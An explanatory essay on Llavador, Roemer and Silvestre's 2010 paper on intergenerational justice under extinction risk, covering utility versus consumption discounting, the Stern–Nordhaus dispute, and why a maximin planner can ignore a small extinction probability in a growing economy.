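# Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre on extinction risk and justice between generations

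## Why the chance of extinction enters the weighing of generations

*Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain* (2010) is a paper in welfare economics, the study of how to rank social outcomes as better or worse. It appeared in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* (volume 46, issue 5, pages 728–761), after a working-paper version of April 2009. Humberto Llavador of Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, John Roemer of Yale University and Joaquim Silvestre of the University of California, Davis, ask how a just planner should share resources between people alive now and people who will live later, if the human species may die out at any date. Their imagined planner, the Ethical Observer, is impartial and ranks paths of welfare across generations by expected utility, which means scoring each possible outcome and weighting the score by the outcome's probability. They place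 the Observer first in an economy where the generations divide a fixed stock of goods, then in one with production, education and capital. The policy problem behind the paper is climate change. In the Stern Review, written for the British government in 2006, the economist Nicholas Stern and his team had called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions, and economists were arguing over how much weight the review's calculations gave to people not yet born.

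### Ethics and facts

Roemer sets out the general framework in a companion paper, *The Ethics of Distribution in a Warming Planet* (2009). He represents each generation by one average person, which leaves aside inequality among people alive at the same time. That person enjoys a bundle of amenities consisting of consumption, leisure, health, education and the state of the biosphere. A utility function u, the same for everyone, converts the bundle into a level of welfare. A path of bundles (z₁, z₂, z₃, …), one for each generation, therefore yields a path of utilities.

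The planner chooses using a social welfare function W and a feasible set Z. W assigns a single number to a whole path of utilities. A utilitarian's W, for example, is the sum u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …. Z contains every path that nature and technology allow, given the capital, skills and environment at the start. It already accounts for the effects of investment, since it includes paths on which more teaching or research today raises productivity later. The planner's task is to find the path in Z with the highest W.

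Roemer insists that W should represent only ethical views and Z only facts about the world. If W is purely ethical, it ought to be symmetric. An impartial planner assigning utilities of 7 and 10 to two generations has no reason to care which generation gets the 10.

Roemer thinks much of the argument over climate policy comes from people putting facts into W. One example comes from William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. Nordhaus compares consumption to trees. If trees grow at 5% a year without cost, then 105 trees next year are equivalent to 100 today. Roemer accepts the arithmetic (at 4% a year, 100 trees become about 5,050 in a century) but says it belongs in Z, because productive capital enlarges what the planner can give to later people and is not a reason to care less about how their lives go. He treats the common remark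 that our descendants will be richer in the same way. Whether they will be richer depends on how much previous generations invest and educate, so the planner can't assume their wealth in advance and has to work it out as part of the solution.

### Discounting welfare and discounting goods

Discounting something means giving it less weight the later it comes. Economists discount two different things, and the difference matters here.

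The utility discount rate, δ, applies to welfare itself. If δ is 1% a year, a unit of welfare next year counts for 1/1.01 of a unit now, and the weight shrinks by the same proportion every year after that. Discounted utilitarianism ranks paths by the sum of these weighted utilities, and Roemer reports that almost all economists working on climate change use it. The consumption discount rate, r, applies to goods. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, defines it as the number of extra units of consumption society would demand for tomorrow's people in return for giving up one unit today, minus one. If society would demand 1.05 units, the rate is 5%.

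The two rates come apart because an extra unit of goods does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Even a planner who gave every generation's welfare the same weight would discount the goods of later people, provided those people were going to be richer. The Ramsey equation, after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who worked on the problem in 1928, states the connection:

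r = δ + ηg

Here r is the consumption discount rate, δ is the utility discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person, all per year. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more unit if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

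The equation follows from the fact that, on the best path, shifting consumption from one year to the next cannot raise total discounted utility. Someone who gives up one unit of consumption this year and invests it gets back 1 + r units next year, where r is the return on capital after depreciation. The utility lost this year must therefore equal the discounted utility gained next year. If marginal utility is c^(−η), where c is consumption, this condition gives (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η = 1 + r, which is approximately the Ramsey equation when the rates are small. In a competitive economy, r also equals the market rate of interest, so the ethical calculation includes a market price.

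Nordhaus's values from 2008, as Roemer reports them, are δ = 1.5% a year, η = 2 and g = 2% a year. Then r = 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5% a year. Four of the 5.5 points come from growth, not from caring less about later people. At 1.5% a year, welfare a hundred years ahead keeps a weight of about 0.22, while at 5.5% a year an extra dollar of consumption at that date is worth less than half a cent today.

Quiggin (2006) pointed out in *Stern and the critics on discounting* that some of the Stern Review's critics confused the two rates. The Review sets δ at only 0.1% a year, but it does not treat a dollar in 2100 as equal to a dollar now. With η = 1 and growth of 1.5% to 2% a year, Quiggin gets a consumption discount rate between 1.6% and 2.1%. At 2.1%, a dollar received in 2100 is worth roughly 12 cents today. The table lists these numbers with Nordhaus's and those that Martin Weitzman, another critic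 of the Review, proposed in 2007.

| | δ (per year) | η | g (per year) | r (per year) | Weight on welfare a century ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.5–2% | 1.6–2.1% | 0.90 |
| Nordhaus, 2008 values | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.22 |
| Weitzman, 2007 values | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 0.14 |

The welfare of someone living a century from now counts nine-tenths as much as ours under Stern's rate and about a fifth as much under Nordhaus's. After one 25-year generation, the weights are about 0.975 under Stern's rate and 0.69 under Nordhaus's.

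Differences of this size can change policy. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), Nordhaus ran a version of DICE whose utility discount rate started at 3% a year, twice the 2008 figure, and declined slowly. The best carbon price for 2005 was $17.12 per ton of carbon. Replacing that rate alone with Stern's 0.1% raised the price to $159. But when Nordhaus kept the 0.1% and also raised η to 2.25, so that the model again matched observed economic data, the price fell to $19.55. A low δ therefore raises the price dramatically only when η is also low, so an argument about δ alone can't settle the policy.

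Stern discounts welfare at 0.1% a year to account for the chance that humanity becomes extinct in any given year. Nordhaus gets his 1.5% by subtracting ηg (4%) from the market return (5.5%). Which of these, if either, is a legitimate reason for discounting welfare is a separate dispute. Stern's figure matters for the 2010 paper because it is a probability, and a planner with any ethical outlook has to decide how to treat the chance of extinction.

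### Maximin as sustainability

Stern and Nordhaus both add up utilities. Roemer slightly overstates his complaint that neither side of the discounting debate questioned this. Nordhaus mentioned in 2006 that one could instead maximize the well-being of the poorest generation, but he did not calculate with that rule, and his DICE model is utilitarian.

The rule Nordhaus mentioned is maximin, which ranks paths by the utility of the worst-off generation. It comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who did not apply it across generations. Roemer reads it as a precise version of the popular demand for sustainability. A planner who seeks the highest level of welfare that every generation, without end, can reach or exceed is maximizing the welfare of the worst-off generation, as maximin requires. This is why the rule is called the sustainabilitarian criterion. It sustains human welfare, not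 nature as such, so in principle people could run down natural resources and still satisfy it, as long as something else made up for the loss.

Roemer's moral reason is that the date of a person's birth is arbitrary. Nobody earns being born in the twenty-first century rather than the twenty-third, so nobody should be better off because of it, unless the advantage takes nothing from the worst-off generation. For example, a generation that invents the steam engine for its own use also leaves the invention to everyone afterwards, and maximin permits later people to live better because of it.

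Roemer acknowledges that maximin has awkward implications. It ranks the utility paths (1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 2, 2, 2, …) equally, although the second makes nearly everybody better off and nobody worse off. It also rules out growth that requires any sacrifice from the worst-off generation. Roemer illustrates the stakes with a separate climate model that the three economists fitted mostly to United States data. The sustainable path gives every generation about 1.31 times the welfare of the year 2000. A path with required welfare growth of 28% per generation, or 1% a year, gives the first generation 1.30 times that welfare and the fourth 2.74 times. Strict maximin rules out this growth path, even though the first generation would give up less than 1% of its welfare and the fourth would be more than twice as well off.

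Roemer finds the growing path attractive. In the lecture slides *Intergenerational and international equity in a warming planet* (2011), he replies that equal welfare is a right, and that people may choose not to enforce it because they want their descendants to do better. This seems reasonable for the first generation, which makes both the choice and the sacrifice. It does mean that Roemer treats maximin as a benchmark for what a society should do, from which people may depart.

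### A lottery over the length of history

The Ethical Observer still needs a way to weigh generations when nobody knows how many there will be. An individual faces a similar uncertainty. As Quiggin notes, a person has around a 1% risk of dying in a typical year, and it makes sense to discount one's own future utility at that rate. A society likewise risks extinction from nuclear war or a large meteor.

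Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre model the risk of extinction as a lottery. The Observer chooses a path of utilities for all the generations that might live, and chance then determines which generation is the last. The prize is the history up to that point. The Observer uses an ethical rule, such as the sum of utilities or the minimum, to score each possible history, multiplies each score by the probability of that history, and picks the path with the highest total. This is expected utility in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, except that the scores express a view about justice rather than a gambler's preferences.

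In the model, the extinction probability p is the fixed chance that each generation is the last, and the survival factor ρ = 1 − p is the chance that humanity survives to the next one. Stern's 0.1% a year corresponds to a p of about 2.5% per 25-year generation. The risk is exogenous, meaning that nothing the Observer chooses can change it. Roemer calls this "a highly unreasonable but simplifying assumption".

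The risk of extinction can change which path a utilitarian prefers, as an invented example shows. Suppose there can be at most two generations, with a 10% chance that the first is also the last. One path gives them utilities of 10 and 4, the other 7 and 7. If survival were certain, a utilitarian would be indifferent, because both paths add up to 14. With the risk, the unequal path has an expected total of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6 and the equal path 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.3, so the utilitarian prefers the path that favors the first generation.

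The figure of 13.6 also equals 10 + 0.9 × 4. The second generation's utility has a weight of 0.9, which is the probability that this generation will exist. This weight acts as a discount factor, but the Observer's W is symmetric and includes no preference for earlier people. The discount comes from the fact that later generations can live only if earlier ones survive, so they are always less likely to exist. This reasoning is older than the Stern Review. Dasgupta traces a version of it to a 1979 book he wrote with Geoffrey Heal, which drew on an argument Menahem Yaari published in 1965.

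An Observer who follows maximin scores the same two paths differently. The unequal path gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the equal path gets 7 whether or not the first generation is the last. With a 10% risk that it is the last, this Observer still chooses the equal path. But if that risk rises above one half, the unequal path scores more than 7, and the maximin Observer also favors the people who are certain to exist.

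## The model and what it proves

### Scoring a history of unknown length

Humanity lasts exactly T generations if it survives the first T − 1 draws of the lottery and loses the next one. The probability of this is

π(T) = p(1 − p)^(T−1) = pρ^(T−1)

If p is 2.5% per generation, the expected length of history is 1/p = 40 generations, or about a thousand years. But T has no upper limit, so the Observer has to choose an infinite path even though humanity is certain to die out eventually.

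Roemer gives the score of a history of T generations under each ethical rule. The last column gives the expected score that the Observer maximizes.

| Rule | Score if generation T is the last | Quantity to maximize (sum over all t) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | u₁ + … + u_T | ρ^(t−1) u_t |
| Sustainabilitarian (maximin) | min(u₁, …, u_T) | ρ^(t−1) min(u₁, …, u_t) |
| Extended Rawlsian | (1 + (T − 1)θ) min(u₁, …, u_T) | ρ^(t−1) (1 + (t − 1)θ) min(u₁, …, u_t) |

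The utilitarian row is discounted utilitarianism with a discount factor of ρ. Generation t's utility counts in every history that lasts at least t generations, so its total weight is pρ^(t−1) + pρ^t + pρ^(t+1) + …, which adds up to ρ^(t−1), the probability that generation t exists.

The sustainabilitarian row gives the discounted sustainabilitarian criterion without a constant factor p, which does not affect the ranking of paths. The discount factor is still ρ, but it now multiplies the lowest utility reached so far.

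Under maximin, an additional generation can never raise the score of a history. The extended Rawlsian criterion addresses this with a number θ, between 0 and 1, that sets how much the length of history counts. A history of ten generations, each with a utility of 7, scores 7 if θ is 0, which is ordinary maximin, and 70 if θ is 1.

Llavador and Silvestre, in *Sostenibilitat per a un planeta que s'escalfa*, a lecture from 2015–16, compare a society whose two generations have utilities of 1 and 99 with one where both have 49. A utilitarian adds the utilities and prefers the first society, by 100 to 98. Discounting the second generation by 2.5% doesn't change the preference (97.5 to 96.8). A sustainabilitarian scores each history by its lowest utility and prefers the equal society, because a low utility early on limits the score of every longer history, however well later people live.

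Maximin places no value on rising welfare. If welfare never rises along the best path, the lowest utility to date is always the current generation's. Roemer points out that the problem then becomes the discounted utilitarian one with the added constraint that no generation may be better off than the one before it.

### Dividing a cake

Llavador and colleagues start with a cake-eating economy, in which the generations share a fixed stock and produce nothing. They find that the utilitarian and the sustainabilitarian recommend the same division.

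The minimum utility to date never exceeds the current generation's utility, so on any path the sustainabilitarian's total is at most the utilitarian's. The utilitarian's best path gives each generation less than the one before, because later generations are less likely to exist. On a declining path, the minimum to date equals current utility, so the two totals are equal. The utilitarian's best path therefore also gives the sustainabilitarian the highest possible total.

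As an invented example, suppose utility is the square root of a generation's slice of the cake and ρ is 0.975. The utilitarian maximizes the sum of ρ^(t−1)√c_t, where c_t is generation t's slice. At the best division, moving a little cake from one generation to another gains nothing, so ρ^(t−1)/(2√c_t) is the same for every generation. Each slice is then ρ², or about 0.951, times the previous one. The first generation gets 1 − ρ² = 4.9% of the cake and the tenth gets 3.1%. Utility falls by 2.5% per generation, the same rate as the chance of being alive.

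Both the sustainabilitarian and the utilitarian need the extinction probability to choose between divisions. A sustainabilitarian who ignored it could not guarantee infinitely many generations any positive minimum slice, so the highest level that all of them could sustain would be zero, and every division would be equally good. Without the discount, the utilitarian would have a similar problem, since slices proportional to 1/t² give utilities proportional to 1/t, whose sum is infinite.

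With θ = 1 in the same example, an extended Rawlsian would instead give each of the first 70 generations an equal slice of slightly under 1% of the cake, and later generations smaller slices. The weight on the minimum to date is tρ^(t−1), which rises until about the fortieth generation. This Observer would therefore like to give the middle generations more than the early ones, but a poor early generation would lower the score of all the later histories.

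### An economy that can grow

The second economy has production, capital and education. Roemer describes it as a generalization of the growth model of Robert Solow, in which output depends on labor and on capital accumulated through investment. Four equations define what is feasible:

u_t = c_t^α ℓ_t^(1−α)

K_t = (1 − d)K_(t−1) + i_t

c_t + i_t = K_t^β w_t^(1−β)

e_t + w_t + ℓ_t = ξe_(t−1)

The first makes utility depend on consumption c and leisure ℓ. Leisure is measured in units of skill, on the view that education makes free time more valuable. In the second, capital K is what remains of the previous generation's capital after depreciation at rate d, plus new investment i. In the third, capital and skilled work w produce a good that people either consume or invest. The exponents α and β lie between 0 and 1.

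The results depend mainly on the last equation, in which the total skill available to a generation for teaching (e), production and leisure is ξ times the skill that the previous generation put into teaching. Roemer sets ξ, the productivity of teaching, at 20 because about 5% of the labor force teaches, so if skill is constant over time, each unit of teaching must produce 20 units of skill. The economy has no climate, no research and no limit on natural resources.

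Llavador and colleagues reported in 2009 that once the model includes production, the two Observers' recommendations differ "in general (but not always)". The argument from the cake still works when the utilitarian's best path never rises, but in an economy that rewards investment, the utilitarian usually wants later generations to be richer.

### When the utilitarian sum becomes infinite

In his first theorem, Roemer proves that the discounted utilitarian sum diverges when ρξ is greater than 1 and converges when it is less than 1. Divergence means some feasible path gives an infinite total. Usually many do, and the sum gives no way to choose the best of them.

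The condition depends on whether education can raise utility at least as fast as the risk of extinction reduces its weight. If a generation puts a share a of its skill into teaching, the next generation has ξa times as much skill. If every generation does this and capital keeps pace, utility eventually grows by a factor of ξa per generation, while its weight is multiplied by ρ. The terms of the sum stop shrinking once ρξa reaches 1. Since a can be any share below 100%, this is possible whenever ρξ is above 1.

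With ξ = 20 and ρ = 0.975, the product is 19.5, far above the threshold. Divergence at this ρ requires utility to rise by only about 2.6% per generation, or 0.1% a year, to cancel the discount, so the result does not depend on an extravagant estimate of what schools can do. In the model, raising the share of skill devoted to teaching from 5% to 5.13% would be enough, provided the growth never stopped.

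The sustainabilitarian doesn't have this problem. In *Sustainability in the Presence of Global Warming*, a 2011 paper for the United Nations Development Programme, Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre explain that the first generation's utility has a maximum because its resources are finite. The minimum utility over all generations can't exceed that maximum, so it can't become infinite.

### Why the sustainabilitarian can ignore extinction

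The central theorem is that, when the utilitarian sum diverges, a sustainabilitarian who takes account of extinction chooses the same path she would choose if extinction were impossible. The extended Rawlsian also chooses this path. In this economy, it gives every generation the same utility, at the highest level that could continue forever, even though some generation will certainly be the last.

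Roemer's intuition is that a very productive education system makes society so wealthy that it can afford to provide for people who may never exist. This is a little loose, because wealth alone is not a reason to accept waste. The loss that comes from favoring the present explains the result better.

A simplified economy, in which skill is the only resource and utility equals skilled leisure, conveys the intuition but is not the published proof. The first generation has 100 units of skill. It can use 5 for teaching and 95 for leisure, which leaves the next generation 100 units, and every later generation can do the same. If it instead uses only 4 for teaching and 96 for leisure, the next generation inherits 80 units, and the highest level of utility that it and its successors can sustain is 76.

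The first generation has gained one unit and every later generation has lost 19. The Observer benefits only if the first generation is the last, which has a probability of 2.5%. The expected minimum falls from 95 to 0.025 × 96 + 0.975 × 76 = 76.5. Favoring several early generations causes even larger losses relative to the gain. An extra hundredth of a unit for each of the first two would leave every later generation about 4 units worse off. The discount reduces the weight of these losses, but much too slowly to make up for their size.

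The trade breaks even when p × 1 = (1 − p) × 19, which gives p = 95% per generation. At that point, ρξ equals 1. The extended Rawlsian puts even more weight on long histories, so losses to later people count for more. In the cake economy, by contrast, a slice saved for later remains one slice, so the equivalent of ξ is 1. This puts ρξ below 1, because no growth offsets the discount.

The theorem shows that, once p is low enough, its exact value has no effect on how the generations should share resources. In this model, an Observer therefore doesn't need to decide whether the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 1% a year. This doesn't imply that extinction is unlikely or unimportant.

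### What an infinite sum does to the utilitarian

When the utilitarian sum diverges, a utilitarian needs another way to compare paths. Economists have proposed overtaking criteria, which compare the totals up to some date instead of the infinite totals. Roemer uses a version that Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra published in 2007. Under this version, one path is at least as good as another if there is a generation T such that the discounted sum up to T is at least as large on the first path and every generation after T is at least as well off on it. The criterion doesn't rank some pairs of paths, because neither path meets this condition relative to the other.

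Roemer reports that, among paths with infinite totals, one that eventually grows faster always ranks above one that eventually grows more slowly. Faster growth requires early generations to consume less and to work and teach more. The utilitarian can always find a path with slightly more sacrifice and growth, so no path is best, and those near the top of the ranking almost starve the early generations.

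In the stripped-down economy, if every generation devotes 95% of its skill to teaching, the first three utilities are 5, 95 and 1,805, and utility keeps growing nineteenfold each generation. If every generation devotes 99%, the first three utilities are 1, 19.8 and about 392. The first 40 generations are worse off on the 99% path than on the 95% path, and the forty-first is the first to be better off. With an extinction risk of 2.5% per generation, the forty-first has a 36% chance of existing. A utilitarian who uses an overtaking criterion still prefers the 99% path.

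Roemer attributes this to utilitarianism rather than the overtaking criterion, but the utility function is also partly responsible. In the model, doubling both consumption and skilled leisure doubles utility, so a rich generation gains as much from an extra bundle of the two as a poor one does. Stern and Nordhaus use functions with diminishing returns to consumption. If the elasticity of marginal utility is 1 or more, steady growth raises utility too slowly for the sum to become infinite at any positive p.

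Diminishing returns give the utilitarian a definite best path, but that path can still require a large sacrifice from the first generation. In the stripped-down economy, the first generation keeps only 2.5 of its 100 units if the utilitarian's elasticity is 1, and about 78 if it is 2. The near-starvation result is therefore a real reason for caution about adding up utilities when investment is very productive, but its severity depends on the elasticity, whose value economists dispute.

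The sustainabilitarian's choice holds up better under diminishing returns, which make the first generation's extra unit worth less and the 19 units that later people lose worth more. This gives her even less reason to depart from equality, and she can still ignore extinction in cases where the utilitarian sum no longer diverges.

### How small the risk has to be

The simple model's limit of 95% per generation corresponds to about 11% a year. This figure is hard to take literally because it depends on each unit of teaching still yielding 20 units of skill when nearly everybody is a teacher, whereas Roemer's estimate comes from an economy in which about one worker in twenty teaches.

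The authors' climate model is more demanding, since it includes research, damage from carbon dioxide and a ceiling on emissions. In 2008 Roemer only conjectured that the utilitarian sum would diverge there too. By 2011 the claim had become firmer. Llavador and colleagues write in their paper for the UN that they had proved the result in 2010 for a sufficiently small p, along an emissions path that stabilizes carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 450 parts per million. They add that Stern's 0.1% a year is small enough. (They print the equivalent as 0.247 per generation, which is a misplaced decimal point for 0.0247.)

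Roemer's 2011 slides put a number on it: the sum diverges if p is below 0.24% a year.

| Model | Per year | Per 25-year generation | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple economy with education | 11.3% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| Climate model, 450 ppm path | 0.24% | 5.8% | 21% |

Stern's figure is below the lower limit by a factor of only 2.4. A planner who believed humanity faced a 25% chance of extinction per century could not rely on Roemer's stated bound.

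The bound may be conservative, however. Roemer presents it as a sufficient condition and does not derive it in the slides. Llavador and colleagues report that the same climate model allows welfare to grow by 2% a year forever. With that growth, the discounted sum would diverge for any constant extinction probability below about 2% a year, which is several times higher than 0.24%. The calculation also takes the emissions path and p as given, and Llavador and Silvestre list the simplified treatment of uncertainty among the limitations of their work.

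The theorem also applies only to level welfare. For a society that wants each generation to live better than the last, Roemer divides generation t's utility by (1 + g)^(t−1), where g is the required growth rate per generation, and maximizes the lowest of the resulting numbers. He conjectures, but does not prove, that this Observer can also ignore extinction whenever the utilitarian sum diverges. The conjecture is nearly right in the stripped-down economy, but ρξ must exceed 1 + g, not just 1, because required growth uses up part of the return on teaching. For growth of 1% a year, 1 + g is 1.28 and ρξ is 19.5, so the condition is easily met. In an economy with less productive investment, the growth that Roemer finds attractive would lower the extinction risk that the Observer could ignore.

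## What the authors accept and reject in the Stern Review's discounting

Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre adopt Stern's figure of 0.1% a year and his reason for it, that humanity may not survive, but they reject the utilitarian sum to which he applied it. Roemer explains the difference by asking what could justify giving less weight to later people's welfare. He sorts the usual answers into three groups, which appeal to the preferences of people alive now, to axioms about ranking infinite paths, and to the uncertain existence of later people.

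### The preferences of the present generation

Many economists treat the generations of humanity as periods in the life of one consumer who never dies. If she values a benefit less the longer she has to wait for it, her best path maximizes a discounted sum of utilities. The utility discount rate measures her impatience.

Others begin with altruistic parents. Suppose each parent's overall utility is her own standard of living plus half of her child's overall utility. The child's overall utility includes half of the grandchild's, and so on, so the first parent's total is

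U₁ = u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃ + ⅛u₄ + …

This is discounted utilitarianism, with a utility discount rate of about 2.8% a year if a generation lasts 25 years.

Roemer objects that both approaches maximize the utility of the first generation alone. One treats society as a single immortal consumer, and the other maximizes U₁, which is the first parent's utility. If parents care only mildly about their children, the planner has to discount their great-grandchildren heavily, although the great-grandchildren had no say. The formula may correctly describe what the first parent wants, but an Ethical Observer, who is supposed to be impartial, has no reason to adopt her wishes.

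### Axioms about infinite paths

The economist Peter Diamond took a more abstract approach in 1965. He required a ranking of infinite utility paths to be monotonic, so that a path improves whenever some generation gains and none loses. He also required it to be continuous, which means roughly that it makes no sudden jumps as one path approaches another. Diamond proved that any complete ranking with both properties favors the present, in the sense that if a later generation is better off than the first, swapping their utilities must improve the path. Tjalling Koopmans had already shown in 1960 that a longer list of axioms leads to a discounted sum.

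Roemer notes that Diamond's axioms rule out undiscounted utilitarianism only because it can't compare two paths with infinite totals. They also rule out maximin because it is not monotonic, and leximin because it is not continuous. Leximin breaks maximin's ties by comparing the next-worst-off generation, then the next. Anyone who sees merit in these rules has grounds to doubt the axioms. The theorems also don't determine the size of the discount rate, which matters most for climate policy.

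Koopmans and Diamond may not have wanted their results used this way. In *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) point out that Koopmans was mainly concerned with an individual consumer's preferences. They also cite a personal communication in which Diamond said that, if the results really rule out fairness between generations, economists should not use them to decide whether to discount later people's welfare.

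### Stern's reason without Stern's sum

The only justification Roemer finds convincing for discounting future people's utility is that those people might not exist. The discount rate is then a fact about the world and does not depend on anybody's impatience or altruism. He notes that Stern wrote in 2008 that this is the only reason to discount their utility. Roemer thinks this is a good argument for a utilitarian, and it supports a rate very close to zero.

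Roemer disagrees with Stern about whether to be a utilitarian. He writes that a utilitarian treats society as a vessel in which only the total amount of utility matters, not how it is divided among persons. Economists often temper this by choosing a high η, so that gains to rich generations count for less, but Roemer considers this remedy ad hoc. An Observer who follows maximin instead can ignore the extinction probability under the conditions of the central theorem.

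Nesje's expert survey gives some support to Roemer's complaint that economists rarely look beyond utilitarianism. The economists surveyed mostly offered technical extensions of discounted utilitarianism, while the philosophers argued more strongly for other ethical approaches.

Roemer is much harsher about Nordhaus and Weitzman, who derive a utility discount rate from market returns. Market returns reflect how impatient people are when they save for themselves, so he argues that the method makes sense only if society is an immortal consumer, though he admits he can't prove that no better justification exists. Chichilnisky and colleagues also distrust market rates, which result from many individual choices in imperfect capital markets and are not meant to measure what we owe to later people.

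Weitzman also argued that unchecked emissions could be so disastrous that the exact discount rate is secondary. Roemer agrees with the conclusion but says it "does not substitute for doing the ethics properly".

### The dispute with Dasgupta

Roemer's case against Dasgupta is weaker. In his 2008 paper, Dasgupta gave two reasons for discounting later consumption: society may be impatient, and later people may be richer. Roemer reasonably asks who "society" is, since our great-grandchildren can hardly be impatient for us to consume something now. But he then dismisses the second reason as an incoherent one for discounting *utility*, when the passage he quotes is about consumption. Roemer himself accepts that an extra unit of consumption should count for less if it goes to richer people.

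He also says that Dasgupta deduces the discount factor from market data. Yet Dasgupta states in the abstract of the same paper that social discount rates are neither ethical primitives nor observable market returns, and that economists should derive them from forecasts and a view of distributive justice. Dasgupta (2006) had separated the study of how the world works from the valuation of its outcomes in *Accounting for well-being*, a comment on the Stern Review, much as Roemer separates Z from W.

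Roemer has better evidence in a 2005 essay in which Dasgupta doubted that well-being adds up across generations as it does within one life, but said that assuming so "helps enormously" in practice. Roemer acknowledges that Dasgupta's position is ambivalent, because Dasgupta also found the philosophers' arguments against impatience hard to rebut.

Dasgupta replied in 2011 that Roemer had misread other economists and misunderstood settled matters. He defended a pluralist approach to ethics and said that Roemer took far too narrow a view of the settings in which economists evaluate policies. The last point seems partly right. A finance ministry choosing between two dams, for example, can't choose the economy's whole future path. It has to take a growth forecast as given, and it needs a consumption discount rate that reflects it.

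In *Once More on Intergenerational Discounting in Climate-Change Analysis*, Roemer (2013) continued to argue that if everyone has an equal right to well-being, whenever they are born, only the possibility that they will not exist can justify discounting their utility. He added that his objection to utilitarianism is independent of the discounting issue, which is why he can endorse Stern's discount rate and reject Stern's objective. Dasgupta (2013) replied in *Response to "Roemer, Mark 1+epsilon"*, whose title uses the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

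### An equal chance, given existence

The best defense of Stern's method comes from Chichilnisky and colleagues, who derive both the utilitarian sum and the extinction discount from a principle of equal treatment. Following the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, they imagine a benefactor who doesn't know which member of society she will become. If there are n people, she has a 1/n chance of becoming each of them, and she ranks outcomes by her expected utility, which is the average of their utilities.

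This doesn't work with infinitely many potential people, because no lottery can give all of them the same positive chance. So the three economists make her chance of becoming a given person proportional to the probability that the person's generation will exist.

In the earlier example of two generations, there is a 10% chance that the first is the last. If each generation consists of one person, the benefactor has a 1/1.9 = 52.6% chance of becoming the first person and a 0.9/1.9 = 47.4% chance of becoming the second. If their utilities are 10 and 4, her expected utility is about 7.16. If both utilities are 7, it is 7. She therefore chooses the unequal path, as a discounted utilitarian would. The second person counts for less only because that person is less likely to live.

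For the lottery to exist, the expected number of people who will ever live must be finite. Chichilnisky and colleagues also assume that utility has an upper and a lower bound, whereas Roemer's utility function has no upper bound. Together, their conditions keep the expected sum of utility finite, so it can't diverge as it can for the utilitarian in Roemer's growth model. The bounds don't guarantee that the first generation's sacrifice will be small, though. On that point, they mostly argue that cheap wind and solar power have reduced the sacrifice climate policy requires of anyone.

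A follower of maximin can accept everything Chichilnisky and colleagues say about extinction and still reject their conclusion. Roemer's Observer also faces a lottery over how long history lasts, but she doesn't treat the division of welfare among people as a gamble over which of them she will be. Chichilnisky and colleagues do, and they reject Rawls's rule because it assumes extreme aversion to risk. The disagreement is over whether a good average is enough to justify the division to the person who ends up with 4.

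### Whether 0.1% a year is a good estimate

Roemer uses Stern's figure of 0.1% a year without testing it. At that constant risk, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Agriculture is already about 10,000 years old, and our species is far older, so the figure looks much too high for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. This long record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe it if humanity had died out early. The figure could still be reasonable for recent man-made dangers such as nuclear war.

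This is awkward for Chichilnisky and colleagues, who base the discount on background hazards that human action barely affects and set aside new hazards that foolish policy might create. If only natural hazards justify discounting, the utility discount rate should probably be well below 0.1% a year.

Another problem is that nobody knows the true annual risk of extinction, and averaging several possible risks gives the wrong chances of survival. To take an invented example, suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.19% or 0.01% a year, and stays the same forever. The average is 0.1%, which is Stern's rate, but the chances of survival are quite different from those Stern's rate implies.

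| Years from now | Chance of survival at exactly 0.1% a year | Chance of survival at 0.19% or 0.01% a year | Effective utility discount rate at that date, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.100% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.8% | 0.092% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 52.7% | 0.035% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 18.4% | 0.010% |

The effective discount rate falls because survival is evidence that the extinction risk is low. If humanity is still alive in a thousand years, the probability that it faces the higher risk will have dropped from 50% to about 14%. Today's planner weights people at each date by the chance that they will exist, and in the distant future almost all of that chance comes from the low-risk case.

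The correction hardly matters for climate damage over the next century, but it makes the weight on damage ten thousand years from now about 4,000 times larger. Chichilnisky and colleagues' extinction discounting can accommodate the correction, since they allow the hazard to vary over time. The sustainabilitarian doesn't need to change her plans either. In the economy with education, the equal path is best whichever hazard applies, so it is also best for an Observer who doesn't know which one she faces.

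### Growth and the worst-off generation

If the choice is between utilitarianism and maximin, maximin's faults matter too. Asheim and Zuber (2016), in *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, object that maximin gives no weight to anyone except the worst-off generation. It therefore rules out even a negligible sacrifice for better-off descendants.

Part of this is easy to fix with leximin. Under leximin, gains above the minimum count as improvements if they don't harm the worst-off, and Roemer notes that it selects the same path as maximin in the three economists' climate model. Using leximin means giving up continuity, which he doesn't much mind.

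Leximin still rules out growth that requires a sacrifice from the worst-off. Roemer replies that there is no obvious reason for early generations to sacrifice themselves for later ones. He also suspects that growth appeals to us largely because it helps the poor, whom a model with one average person per generation leaves out. In a model with rich and poor people, he would consider raising the poor to the level of the rich over some period and then sustaining that level.

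His more practical reply is to let society require a rate of growth. In the climate model, if that rate is 1% a year, only the first generation is worse off than it would be with level welfare. It spends 3.7% of its time teaching instead of 2.8%, and has about 0.85% less consumption and 0.85% less skilled leisure.

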